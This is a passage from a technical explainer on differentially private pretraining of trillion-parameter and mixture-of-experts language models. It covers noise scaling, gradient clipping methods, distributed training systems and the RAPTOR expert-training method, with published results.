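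Getting back to 0.04 requires the noise-batch ratio to fall by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. A batch 32 times larger (16 million sequences) is not quite enough, because each sequence would then take part in 32 times as many steps, and keeping ε = 2 would require a noise multiplier of roughly 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 0.61. The table shows the results for a trillion parameters, 100,000 steps and ε = 2.

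| Batch size | Dataset | Noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 518,000 sequences, as for VaultGemma | 13 trillion tokens | 1.2 |
| 16 million sequences | 13 trillion tokens | about 0.09 |
| the whole dataset at every step | 13 trillion tokens | about 0.075 |
| 16 million sequences | 410 trillion tokens | 0.04 |

Larger batches therefore remove most of the excess noise but can't bring it down to VaultGemma's level, even if every step uses the whole dataset. Reaching that level would also require a larger dataset, a higher ε or fewer steps. In the last row, both the batch and the dataset are 32 times larger, so each sequence takes part as often as in VaultGemma's training and the noise multiplier can stay at 0.61. The run would process 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or 1,700 per parameter, and take 10²⁸ operations. That is near the low end of the extrapolation from the scaling law, though the two estimates rest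 on quite different reasoning.

A model can still learn when the noise has the same norm as the gradient. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter GPT on 600 million tokens at ε = 8. The best batch sizes were 1,024 to 4,096 sequences, where the norm of the noise was about equal to the clipping limit. Larger batches had less noise but left too few training steps, only 36 at the largest size. Even at its best, the private model had a loss of 6.33, compared with 4.10 for ordinary training with the same batch size.

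The length of the noise vector may also be a misleading measure of the harm it does. The noise is equally large in each of the d directions, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ at VaultGemma's settings, however many parameters the model has. If only a few directions matter for learning, most of the noise in a larger model may do little harm.

### Two theories of the cost of size

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that the cost of privacy must grow with the number of parameters p in the worst case. Divided by the number of examples n, their lower bound on the extra loss per example is, up to a constant factor,

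√p/(εn).

The bound assumes that the loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, that the parameters stay within a region of fixed size, and that each example's loss changes at a limited rate as the parameters move. A form of noisy gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of the bound, so no algorithm can do much better than this on the hardest problems. If p grows a thousandfold, n must grow 32 times to keep the bound from increasing, as in the noise calculation.

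The hardest problems for private training are simple. In one example, each person answers p unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a model with one parameter per question must learn the average answer to each. A private algorithm must add noise to all p averages, and knowing one average doesn't help estimate the others. Bassily and colleagues based their proof on known limits on releasing many such averages privately.

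A similar result holds for DP-SGD on linear regression, where the algorithm also has to estimate every coefficient. *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in the estimated coefficients when every step uses the full dataset. The part of the bound due to privacy noise grows with the number of coefficients.

Language models may be much easier than this, because their parameters don't hold unrelated facts about the data in the way the table does. Jain and Thakurta (2014), in *(Near) Dimension Independent Risk Bounds for Differentially Private Learning*, had already found private algorithms whose error bounds do not explicitly depend on the number of parameters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, then proved a result of this kind for DP-SGD itself. Let G₀ be the greatest possible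 length of the average gradient, and G_k the greatest length that can remain after removing its components in the best-chosen k directions. If G_k ≤ G₀/k^c for some c above ½, the extra loss is at most on the order of

G₀D × (√log(1/δ)/(εn))^(2c/(1+2c)),

where D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. The number of parameters doesn't appear. This is compatible with the 2014 lower bound because Li and colleagues let the parameters range freely and require the gradient to be weak in most directions. They still assume a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

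To test whether real gradients are concentrated in this way, Li and colleagues fine-tuned about seven million parameters of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews. Accuracy was about 90% at ε = 8 and 92% without privacy. They collected 2,000 gradients during training and found the directions in which these were strongest. When they trained again using only the part of each gradient in the top 100 directions, while still adding noise to all seven million coordinates, the model did as well as before.

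Li and colleagues say this result doesn't fully validate their condition, and the measured concentration looks too weak for the theorem. The strength of the kth direction fell as about k^−0.6. If that continues, the total remaining after the top k directions shrinks only as about k^−0.1, whereas the theorem needs it to shrink faster than k^−0.5. Random differences between batches may account for part of that slow decline. Fine-tuning is also the easy case, because the model has already learned the language and needs only a small adjustment.

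### Which theory fits pretraining better?

The most direct evidence on pretraining is in a formula that McKenna and colleagues fitted to their BERT runs as a check on the main method:

L = E + A/M^0.47 + B/n^0.12 + C × s^0.95 × M^0.07.

Here M is the number of parameters, n is the number of examples processed, s is a rescaled version of the noise-batch ratio, and A, B, C and E are constants. The last term is the damage from noise. It grows only as M^0.07, so a thousand times as many parameters would increase it by 62%. If the damage grew in proportion to the Euclidean length of the noise vector, which scales as the square root of M, it would increase 32-fold. McKenna and colleagues prefer their interpolated results to this formula because they chose the rescaling by eye. The formula was also fitted only to models below a billion parameters. Even so, an exponent this small is hard to reconcile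 with the worst case.

Experiments on the structure of gradients suggest an intermediate answer. Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, looked at image classifiers, where the gradient of each layer is a matrix. In one layer, the gradient had most of its strength in about six directions, and adding noise at ε = 4 raised this effective number to 483. They show that the strongest direction remains recoverable if the batch size exceeds

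σC(√m + √n)/(s₁ − s₂)

for an m × n matrix, where σ is the noise multiplier, C is the clipping limit, and s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the gradient's two strongest directions. If a layer becomes ten times wider in both dimensions, the noise vector becomes ten times longer, but this minimum batch size grows only about threefold, provided the gap between s₁ and s₂ stays the same.

Wang and colleagues found that doubling a model's width calls for a batch 41% larger, which follows the same square-root rule. If a model were made a thousand times larger by widening alone, its layers would be 32 times wider, and the batch would have to grow about 5.6 times instead of 32. Wang and colleagues also derived rules for adjusting each layer's learning rate as a private model gets wider. With these rules, settings found on narrow models worked at least as well on wide ones as settings tuned for each width,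 on networks including GPT-2. This would matter a great deal at a trillion parameters, where tuning by trial and error would take too much compute.

Attempts to use this structure to train better models have had mixed results. Shanmugam and colleagues applied orthogonalization, a step used in the Muon optimizer, to noisy gradient matrices. It keeps a matrix's directions but makes them all equally strong. With batches of 4,096, this raised the accuracy of a large image classifier by 20.9 points over plain DP-SGD. With small batches it made results worse, because most of the directions it strengthened were noise. In language modelling, Gaponov and colleagues found private Muon slightly better than private Adam at small batch sizes but worse near the best batch size, where its loss was 6.51 against Adam's 6.33. Their error bound for private Muon still grows with the number of parameters, and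 its conditions did not hold in any of their language-model runs, so it can't yet be used to predict results at scale.

Together, the results are evidence against the harm from noise growing as √d in pretraining, but they don't show that larger models suffer no extra harm, and none comes from a model with more than a billion parameters. Even without extra harm, private training of a trillion-parameter model would take a lot of compute, because it would need batches at least as large as VaultGemma's and each token would take a thousand times as much compute to process. Repeating VaultGemma's 53 trillion tokens would take 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 33 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of the additional parameters might also be wasted, since McKenna and colleagues found that with a modest ε and a fixed dataset, enlarging the model eventually stops helping, even with unlimited compute.

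## Can private training fit on the hardware that trains the largest models?

Private training can probably fit on this hardware, but not with the usual form of clipping. The fastest private implementations run at about 90% of the speed of ordinary training, a small loss next to the 600-fold or greater increase in operations that the scaling law implies. Memory and communication are harder problems. DP-SGD needs the length of each example's gradient, which ordinary training never calculates, and for a trillion-parameter model hundreds of chips would each hold a part of that gradient. The practical remedy is to clip each layer's or each chip's part separately. This can lower accuracy, and no published test seems to have measured by how much in pretraining a large language model.

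### Why DP-SGD needs more than the batch gradient

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. Take a layer that turns d numbers per token into p numbers, and an example of T tokens. In the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, the layer receives an input vector a_t for each token t. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and produces a vector g_t for each token, which describes how the loss depends on the layer's output. The example's gradient for this layer is the d × p matrix

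M = a₁g₁ᵀ + a₂g₂ᵀ + … + a_Tg_Tᵀ,

where each term contains every entry of a_t multiplied by every entry of g_t.

Ordinary training needs only the sum of M over the batch. M is a sum over the tokens of one example, so the batch sum runs over every token of every example. A chip can compute it as one matrix multiplication with a running total, without forming a separate matrix for any example.

DP-SGD must multiply each example's gradient by a clipping factor, min(1, C/n), where C is the clipping limit and n is the gradient's L2 norm over all layers. The simplest implementation stores every example's full gradient until it has calculated n. At two bytes per number, each gradient takes 2 GB for a model with a billion parameters and 2 TB for one with a trillion.

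The program doesn't need to store the per-example gradients. Once it has the clipping factors, it can multiply each g_t by its example's factor and do the usual matrix multiplication, which gives the sum of the clipped gradients. It therefore needs only one number, n, from each example.

### Two exact ways to find the length

The squared length of an example's whole gradient is the sum of the squared lengths of the layers' gradient matrices M. Fast gradient clipping computes M for one layer, sums the squares of its entries, and discards it before moving to the next layer. This takes memory for p × d numbers per example.

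Ghost clipping gets the same result without forming M. Multiplying out the squared length gives

‖M‖² = Σ_s Σ_t (a_s · a_t)(g_s · g_t),

where s and t both run over all the tokens. The program needs only two T × T tables of dot products, or 2T² numbers per example.

For example, suppose two tokens have inputs a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1) and output gradients g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1). The rows of M are (2, 1) and (0, 1), so fast gradient clipping computes a squared length of 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6. In ghost clipping, the table for the inputs has entries 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the table for the output gradients has entries 4, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products also gives 4 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 6.

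The better method depends on the length of the text. For a layer with 16,384 inputs and 16,384 outputs, one example requires the following.

| | 1,024 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient clipping, numbers stored | 268 million | 268 million |
| Ghost clipping, numbers stored | 2.1 million | 34 billion |
| Fast gradient clipping, multiplications | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| Ghost clipping, multiplications | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |

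Ghost clipping needs 128 times less memory than fast gradient clipping at 1,024 tokens, the same amount at about 11,600 tokens, and 128 times more at 131,072 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, its tables for one example in one layer would take up 69 GB of an 80 GB GPU, even at two bytes per number. A program could calculate the tables in small tiles instead of storing them whole, but at that length it would still do 16 times as many multiplications as fast gradient clipping.

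Some software picks the method that uses less memory for each layer. Memory use then never exceeds p × d numbers per example, or about 0.5 GB for this layer. That is manageable for one long document but not for a large batch processed at once.

### Avoiding the second backward pass

An example's clipping factor depends on its gradient in every layer, so the program can't calculate it until the backward pass has reached the first layer. Fast gradient clipping and ghost clipping then run the backward pass again, with each example's loss multiplied by its clipping factor. A full second pass increases the computation from the usual six operations per parameter per token to about ten.

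Book-keeping avoids a second backward pass by storing the vectors g_t from the first. Once the program has the clipping factors, it only does the final matrix multiplication for each layer. The number of operations stays close to six, but the stored vectors take up memory.

*On the accuracy and efficiency of group-wise clipping in differentially private optimization* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces how much these methods have sped up private training. Private training was once 24 times slower than ordinary training on a small image network. Later software reduced the slowdown to 9 times, ghost clipping to about 2 times and book-keeping to 1.1 times, though these figures come from different models.

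Google's software processes a few examples at a time and stores only their gradients. According to *JAX-Privacy*, ghost clipping needs special code for particular layer types and is hard to check for errors. Mistakes in private training can be difficult to notice because a model trained with too little noise learns better. On one GPU, Google's software trained transformers of about 1 to 100 million parameters at 62% to 75% of the speed of ordinary training.

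*VaultGemma* describes the same approach at a larger scale. Each of the 2,048 chips processed four sequences in parallel and repeated this 64 times before each update. The total capacity of 524,288 sequences per update is slightly more than the expected batch of 517,989 because random sampling makes the batch size vary.

If a chip processes one example at a time, the ordinary gradient calculation gives that example's gradient, and finding the gradient's norm takes almost no extra computation. This approach suits very long documents, but the chip needs enough memory for two full gradients, one for the current example and one for the running total.

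### Estimating the length with random projections

Ullah and colleagues reduce the memory further by estimating the length. Let A be the matrix with rows a_t and G the matrix with rows g_t, so that M = AᵀG. Their method, DP-SGD with randomized clipping, draws a random p × k matrix P, where k is small and the entries are Gaussian with variance 1/k. It calculates GP first and then Aᵀ(GP), which has only k columns. The squared length of this small matrix equals ‖M‖² on average.

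Multiplying in this order avoids forming M or a T × T table. The program stores about kT + pk numbers, so memory grows linearly with text length. For the 16,384-wide layer with k = 32, that is 4.7 million numbers at 131,072 tokens, compared with 268 million for fast gradient clipping.

In the worst case, when M has rank one, the estimated squared length has a standard deviation of √(2/32), or 25% of the true value. An underestimate weakens privacy because the program then clips too little, and the example contributes more than the noise was meant to hide.

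After clipping, an example's gradient can exceed the limit by the ratio of its true length to its estimated length, so the privacy proof has to cover the estimation error. Ullah and colleagues bound the distribution of this random ratio for every possible gradient and include the bound in the privacy accounting. This requires slightly more noise. In one experiment with ε = 0.7, the noise multiplier rose 7%, from 4.07 to 4.35.

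Ullah and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, on texts of 4,096 tokens. They compared it with fast gradient clipping, which for texts this long needs half as much memory as ghost clipping in the model's largest linear layer. With k = 32, peak memory fell by 15% to 40%, depending on the layer. The memory for finding the gradient's length fell by 99% in the largest layer, but both methods also have to store the layer's inputs and output gradients. They also report that the method halved the compute for the largest layer. Estimating the gradient's length alone took 98% fewer operations, so the compute figure presumably includes other work.

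Randomized clipping barely changed accuracy. At ε = 2, models trained with it answered 61.3% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, against 61.4% with exact clipping. They classified 95.6% of BBC news articles correctly, against 94.1%. But these tasks may be too easy to reveal a small loss, since at ε = 9 the private models did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on both. The experiments also used texts much shorter than 100,000 tokens, the length at and above which the method should help most.

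### What splitting the model adds

Everything so far assumes that one chip has access to an example's whole gradient. VaultGemma was small enough for Google to keep a complete copy of the model on every chip, so each chip could clip the gradients of its own sequences without information from the others.

*Zero Redundancy Distributed Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed for a typical training setup with the Adam optimizer at 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameters, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need 16 TB, enough to fill 200 GPUs with 80 GB each, before counting activations (the intermediate values from the forward pass). Much smaller models are also split across chips. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google split a non-private seven-billion-parameter model 16 ways,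 while each chip held a full copy of the two-billion-parameter version.

The effect on clipping depends on how the developer splits the model. In fully sharded training, each chip stores a fraction of every layer. To run a layer, the chip collects the missing parameters from the others, processes its own examples and then discards those parameters. Since each example goes through all the layers on the same chip, that chip can still calculate the length of the example's full gradient. However, a second backward pass requires the chip to collect the parameters three times per step instead of twice.

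PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* describes such a system for Opacus, a widely used library for private training. On eight 80 GB GPUs, it could fine-tune 7.5 billion parameters of Llama-3 8B, whereas training with a full copy on each GPU ran out of memory even with one example at a time. This version is inefficient for large batches because the GPUs exchange gradients after both backward passes of every small batch. With 64 small batches per update, as in VaultGemma's training, the GPUs would exchange gradients 128 times, when once should be enough.

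For models above 100 billion parameters, PyTorch describes combining sharding with three other techniques. Tensor parallelism divides a layer's matrix between chips, pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, and context parallelism divides a long sequence. The Opacus release supported none of them for this kind of private training.

With tensor or pipeline parallelism, no single chip has an example's whole gradient. To get the length needed for clipping, the chips can each compute the squared length of their own part and add the results. This takes little communication, since each chip sends only one number per example. The delay is more of a problem, because the backward pass reaches the first layers last, and chips holding later layers can't clip until those holding the first layers finish. Until then, they must store their part of the example's gradient or keep enough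 data to calculate it again.

### Clipping each part separately

A developer can avoid the delay by giving each layer or chip its own clipping limit. If each of M layers or chips has a limit of C/√M, the whole clipped gradient still has length at most C, so the same noise gives the same privacy guarantee.

However, clipping on each chip separately gives a different gradient. In the earlier three-document example, clipping to a length of 1 turned the letter's gradient from (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). If the two parameters are on different chips, each with a limit of 0.71, the letter's gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), which points in a different direction. The forum post's gradient, (0, −2), becomes (0, −0.71) instead of (0, −1). It is 29% shorter because the second chip can't use the first chip's unused limit, while the noise stays the same.

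He, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how much accuracy models lose at ε = 8 when each layer's gradient has a fixed limit, in *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping*. An image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.9% to 67.8% accuracy. RoBERTa-base, a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, fell from 91.7% to 89.7%. One reason is that gradients grow at different times in different layers, so limits that suit the start of training don't suit the end.

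Their remedy is to adjust each layer's limit during training to follow the typical length of its gradients. The adjustments reveal something about the data, so they use 1% to 10% of the privacy budget. With adjusted limits, per-layer clipping matched or outperformed whole-gradient clipping over the same number of passes through the data.

Bu and colleagues got similar results without adjusting the limits, by rescaling every layer's gradient to nearly the same length. Per-layer clipping then lowered accuracy on the film reviews by about half a percentage point. They conclude that this accuracy loss shrinks as models grow, which would be encouraging for very large models, but on the film reviews it was slightly larger for RoBERTa-large (0.57 points) than for RoBERTa-base (0.45 points). Their theoretical bound on convergence also gets worse with more clipping groups, by at least a factor of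 three from one group to 100.

These results come from image classification and fine-tuning, so they may not apply to pretraining. Clipping the whole gradient does little harm in pretraining, but clipping parts of it separately could still weaken the signal relative to the noise.

### FlashDP

Per-layer clipping also makes private training faster, because a layer's clipping factor no longer depends on the rest of the model. The program can clip each layer's gradient right after calculating it, without running a second backward pass or storing vectors for later.

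*FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to reduce the traffic between a GPU's main memory and its much smaller but faster on-chip memory. It calculates blocks of the per-example gradients on the chip, finds their lengths, clips them, adds noise and writes only the combined result back to main memory. The table compares it with other methods on GPT-2 Large, all with per-layer clipping, batches of two and sequences of 1,024 tokens. Figures are relative to ordinary training, which is set to 1.00.

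| Method | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Opacus, storing every example's gradient | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| Ghost clipping | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Book-keeping | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| FlashDP | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Book-keeping slowed training much more here than the 1.1-fold that Bu and colleagues report. The difference could come from the sequence length, the hardware or how well each team tuned its competitors' code.

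In their largest test of FlashDP, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-13B at 90% of the speed of non-private training, using pipeline parallelism to split the model across four A100 GPUs. They checked model quality only on GPT-2 Small, where the loss matched that of standard per-layer DP-SGD to four decimal places. This is evidence that FlashDP does the same calculation as the standard method, but they did not compare per-layer clipping with whole-gradient clipping.

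### Has anyone privately trained a 100-billion-parameter model?

The 2023 paper on zero redundancy training introduced DP-ZeRO, which combines fully sharded training with per-layer clipping. According to the paper, DP-ZeRO was the first system to train certain models with DP, including a GPT model with 100 billion trainable parameters. On up to 256 A100 GPUs and with sequences of 2,048 tokens, it ran at more than 95% of the speed of ordinary training for a model with 26 billion parameters and roughly matched ordinary training for one with 100 billion.

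Bu and colleagues measured only speed in the 100-billion-parameter run. They report no loss, accuracy or privacy budget for it, and they don't name a dataset because, they explain, an efficiency test needs only the dimensions of the data. The paper's accuracy results are for an image classifier with 300 million parameters. In their MLSys conference slides, *Zero Redundancy Distributed Learning with Differential Privacy*, Bu, Chiu and colleagues (2026) also describe the focus of the evaluation as system efficiency. The run shows that private training steps can be fast at this size, but it did not produce a private model that anyone could test.

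The ratio of private to ordinary training speed also looks better on large systems partly because ordinary training is less efficient there. Clipping and noise add roughly two-thirds of an operation to the usual six per parameter per token, which would make private training about 90% as fast if arithmetic took all the time. When the GPUs also spend time exchanging parameters, the extra arithmetic is a smaller share of the total time. For an image model with 1.8 billion parameters, private training ran at 83% of ordinary speed with the least sharding and at 95% to 97% with full sharding.

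Large training runs save time and memory by using low-precision arithmetic, such as the 16-bit format fp16. Programs that use fp16 usually multiply the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero, then divide the gradients by the same factor. In private training, clipping already cancels the factor, so the division makes the gradients far too small. Bu and colleagues recommend instead using bf16, a 16-bit format with a wider range, without scaling.

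In 2022, He and colleagues privately fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a separate clipping limit for each device. At ε = 1, it summarized text better than the largest GPT-2 did after non-private fine-tuning. However, according to Bu and colleagues, the team trained only about 0.1% of GPT-3's parameters. Because GPT-2 is a much weaker model, the comparison also doesn't show how much the separate limits reduced accuracy.

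More recent work has not brought private training to the scale of the largest models. *JAX-Privacy* reports that Google privately fine-tuned multi-billion-parameter models on thousands of machines, but gives no accuracy figures.

A trillion-parameter model would probably also need tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several chips. The DP-ZeRO slides recommend keeping each clipping group on one chip, so each group would be a slice of a layer, smaller than the per-layer groups in the accuracy tests. The chips sharing a layer could instead add up the squared lengths of their gradient slices before clipping. This would preserve per-layer clipping but require an extra exchange between chips for every layer.

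## What changes when the model is a mixture of experts?

DP-SGD can train a mixture of experts (MoE), but the usual methods for balancing load across the experts break its privacy proof. The noise it adds also keeps experts that receive little data from learning much. The published experiments seem to cover only fine-tuning of fairly small models that already had a good router, whereas private pretraining would also have to train the router.

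### Active and total parameters

In an MoE layer, a small linear layer called the router scores every expert for each token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the token goes to the k experts with the highest probabilities. The MoE layer then adds up those experts' outputs, weighted by their probabilities. Google's Switch Transformer uses k = 1, while the open model OLMoE sends each token to 8 of 64 experts.

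DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, but DP-SGD would add noise to all 1.6 trillion. The earlier estimate of 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter comes from models without experts, so it's unclear whether to multiply it by the active or the total parameter count. With the active count, private pretraining would take 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, or 1.5 to 150 times as many as DeepSeek used. With the total count, it would take about 50 to 5,000 times as many. A private scaling law for MoE models could settle this, but nobody seems to have fitted one.

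### Why load balancing breaks the privacy proof

Without some correction, routers tend to favour a few experts. An expert that happens to do well gets more tokens, improves further and attracts still more, while others stay untrained. The standard remedy is a balancing loss,

N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N),

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. The loss is 1 when the load is even and N when every token goes to one expert with certainty. The developer adds a small multiple of it to the prediction loss. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the modern MoE layer, reported much worse models without any balancing loss. *OLMoE* (2024) also found that pretraining went better with one, even after only a few billion tokens.

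DP-SGD assumes that removing one example changes the clipped sum by at most the clipping limit. This holds only if no example's gradient depends on the rest of the batch, and a balancing loss creates that dependence. Suppose a batch has four one-token documents, and three go to expert 1 and one to expert 2. The balancing loss pushes every token away from expert 1 with a strength proportional to the difference between the two experts' shares of the tokens, which is 0.5. Removing one of the three documents lowers the difference to 0.33, so the gradients of all the remaining documents change. Each of their clipped gradients could move by up to twice the limit. In a batch of 1,024, the sum could in principle shift by 2,047 times the limit, while the noise is only large enough to hide a shift equal to the limit.

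Limits on expert capacity cause the same problem. Many systems give each expert a fixed number of slots and drop the tokens that don't fit, so one document can crowd out another's tokens. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker can use such limits to change a model's output on other inputs in the same batch. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that dropped tokens can also leak information between inputs. For DP-SGD, every expert should process all the tokens routed to it.

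A newer method, described in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), needs no balancing loss. It adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score, lowering the bias for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones. But the adjustments depend on exact token counts, which are private. Someone who knew every other document in the batch could subtract those documents' tokens from the counts and see which experts the remaining document used.

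Routing can reveal a lot about the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the experts that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose for each token. Even the total number of tokens sent to each expert is informative for a single input. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a simple classifier given only these counts for a stretch of DNA identified the correct source genome out of 16 in 54.9% of cases. Counts over a large batch reveal far less about one document, but DP still requires a program to add noise if it uses them.

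### Treating the experts as one dense block

Tholoniat, Inan and colleagues were apparently the first to train an MoE model with DP (*Differentially Private Training of Mixture of Experts Models*, 2024). They fine-tuned Switch-base-8, which has eight experts per MoE layer and about 308 million parameters. They removed the balancing loss because the pretrained router already spread tokens well across experts, and otherwise applied DP-SGD as if the model had no experts.

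Tholoniat and colleagues also had to compute each example's gradient inside an expert. Methods such as ghost clipping require a record of which tokens belong to which example, but an expert receives tokens from many examples in one mixed list. The researchers gave each example its own list and padded the shorter lists with zeros to match the longest. If four examples send 10, 1, 0 and 1 tokens to an expert, it then processes 40 entries instead of 12. They also derived a method without padding, which uses the router's record of where each token came from. If the experts are on different chips, the chips have to exchange parts of that record.

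At ε = 8, the private model classified 92.0% of film reviews correctly (SST-2), compared with 94.5% without privacy. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 78.7%, compared with 85.4% without privacy.

### What goes wrong with 128 experts

*RAPTOR* (Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues, September 2026) argues that treating a mixture-of-experts model as one block harms the experts through clipping, scaling and noise.

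The clipping problem arises because every document uses the shared layers, such as attention, and these layers often dominate the document's gradient. Suppose the gradient has length 4 in the shared layers and 0.5 in an expert. The total length is 4.03, so clipping to 1 shrinks the expert's part to 0.12, although 0.5 was already within the limit. Raising the limit to 4 would avoid most of this shrinkage but quadruple the noise.

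To see the other two effects, suppose a batch of 4,096 documents is split among 128 experts, with each document going to one expert, so the average expert gets 32. Suppose also that the average clipped gradient of each expert's documents has length 0.5, the clipping limit and noise multiplier are both 1, and each expert has a million parameters. The noise vector for each expert then has length √1,000,000 = 1,000.

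| Expert | Documents | Length of summed gradient | Relative to noise | Scale after dividing by 4,096 | Scale after dividing by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 256 | 128 | 12.8% | 1/16 | 8 |
| Average | 32 | 16 | 1.6% | 1/128 | 1 |
| Rarely used | 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 1/2,048 | 1/16 |

"Scale" here means the size of the update relative to the average gradient of the expert's own documents. Dividing by the size of the whole batch makes an average expert's update 128 times too small by this measure. Dividing by the number of documents the expert received would fix the scale but reveal that number, which is private.

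The noise is harder to deal with. All three experts get the same amount, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 128 times as high in the busy expert as in the rarely used one. Changing the divisor doesn't help, because it rescales signal and noise together. The rarely used expert would need a batch 16 times larger to match the average one.

### How RAPTOR trains the experts

RAPTOR starts from a pretrained model and works as follows, where B is the expected batch size and E is the number of experts per layer.

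1. Freeze the router and drop the balancing loss.
2. Run public text through the router and choose the MoE layer that spreads documents most evenly. Only this layer's experts will learn.
3. Give each private document one owner, the expert with the largest total router weight over the document's tokens. Other experts still help process the document, but only the owner learns from it.
4. Draw a random batch and update the shared layers, with their own clipping limit and noise, dividing by B.
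5. Draw another batch and update every expert. Each one sums the clipped gradients of the documents it owns, adds noise and divides by B/E. An expert with no documents gets an update of pure noise, since skipping it would reveal that it had none.

The program repeats the last two steps throughout training. When it updates the experts, it gives more weight to documents the model still gets wrong.

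The divisor B/E, which is 32 in the example above, is safe because it depends only on public settings. It gives the right scale when loads are even, but it makes the busy expert's update eight times too large. The Adam optimizer largely cancels such constant factors, as Dm and colleagues point out, so the exact choice may matter little.

The privacy proof uses parallel composition, a rule stated in *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025). If private computations run on disjoint parts of a dataset, their combined ε is the largest individual ε, and their combined δ is the largest individual δ. If a letter is assigned only to expert 17, removing it leaves the sums for the other 127 experts unchanged. With ε = 0.01 for each expert's update, the total ε for updating all 128 is 0.01, while simple addition would give 1.28. Privacy loss still accumulates over training steps and between the shared layers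 and the experts. In the experiments with eight experts, the shared layers got 90% of the privacy budget.

Ordinary DP-SGD also updates all experts for the same privacy loss as updating one, because it clips each document's whole gradient. The benefit of single ownership is that one expert can use the full expert clipping limit. If a document's gradient were spread evenly over eight experts, clipping them jointly to a norm of 1 would leave at most 0.35 for each. But under single ownership, the other seven experts learn nothing from the document.

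### How much does it help?

Dm and colleagues fine-tuned Switch-base-8 on four language tasks. Their main baseline was private LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | LoRA, ε = 1 | RAPTOR, ε = 1 | LoRA, ε = 8 | RAPTOR, ε = 8 | LoRA without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.94 | 92.90 | 93.92 | 94.15 | 94.69 |
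| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 76.91 | 78.42 | 79.36 | 81.32 | 86.55 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 80.38 | 83.30 | 82.48 | 85.26 | 91.20 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 81.19 | 84.08 | 82.68 | 85.92 | 90.96 |

RAPTOR also beat LoRA on every task at ε = 4. The largest gain was 3.24 points, on QQP at ε = 8. On OLMoE, which has about seven billion parameters, the gains ranged from 0.32 to 2.18 points at ε = 8 and from 0.70 to 4.50 points at ε = 1.

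Some of these differences are tiny. The 0.23-point gain on SST-2 at ε = 8 amounts to two of the 872 test sentences, and each result is from a single run. Dm and colleagues also compared RAPTOR with their own run of the dense-block method, which scored 90.37% on SST-2 and 76.70% on MNLI at ε = 8, giving RAPTOR leads of 3.8 and 4.6 points. Tholoniat and colleagues had reported 92.0% and 78.7% for the same method with a slightly larger δ, which would reduce those leads to 2.2 and 2.6 points.

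Most of the learning seems to happen outside the experts. When Dm and colleagues froze all the experts and trained only the shared layers at ε = 8, accuracy was within 0.7 points of RAPTOR's on three tasks and 3.2 points lower on MNLI. Training only the experts left accuracy close to chance on MNLI and QNLI. Replacing the separate clipping limits with a single one lowered accuracy by at most 0.62 points, and dividing by B instead of B/E lowered it by at most 0.98. Updating the shared layers and experts together instead of in turn lowered it by up to 2.09. Separate clipping limits and division by B/E therefore help less than the alternating schedule, at least with eight experts. A model with hundreds of experts might benefit more from them, but it would also have fewer documents per expert.

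### What would private pretraining need?

RAPTOR depends on a router that has already been trained. In pretraining, the router starts out random and has to learn along with the rest of the model. DP-SGD can still guarantee privacy, because it can clip the router's gradients and add noise to them like any others. The main obstacle is that the router might not learn to divide tokens usefully among the experts. Rarely used experts get updates that are mostly noise, which could make them worse and lead the router to send them even fewer tokens.

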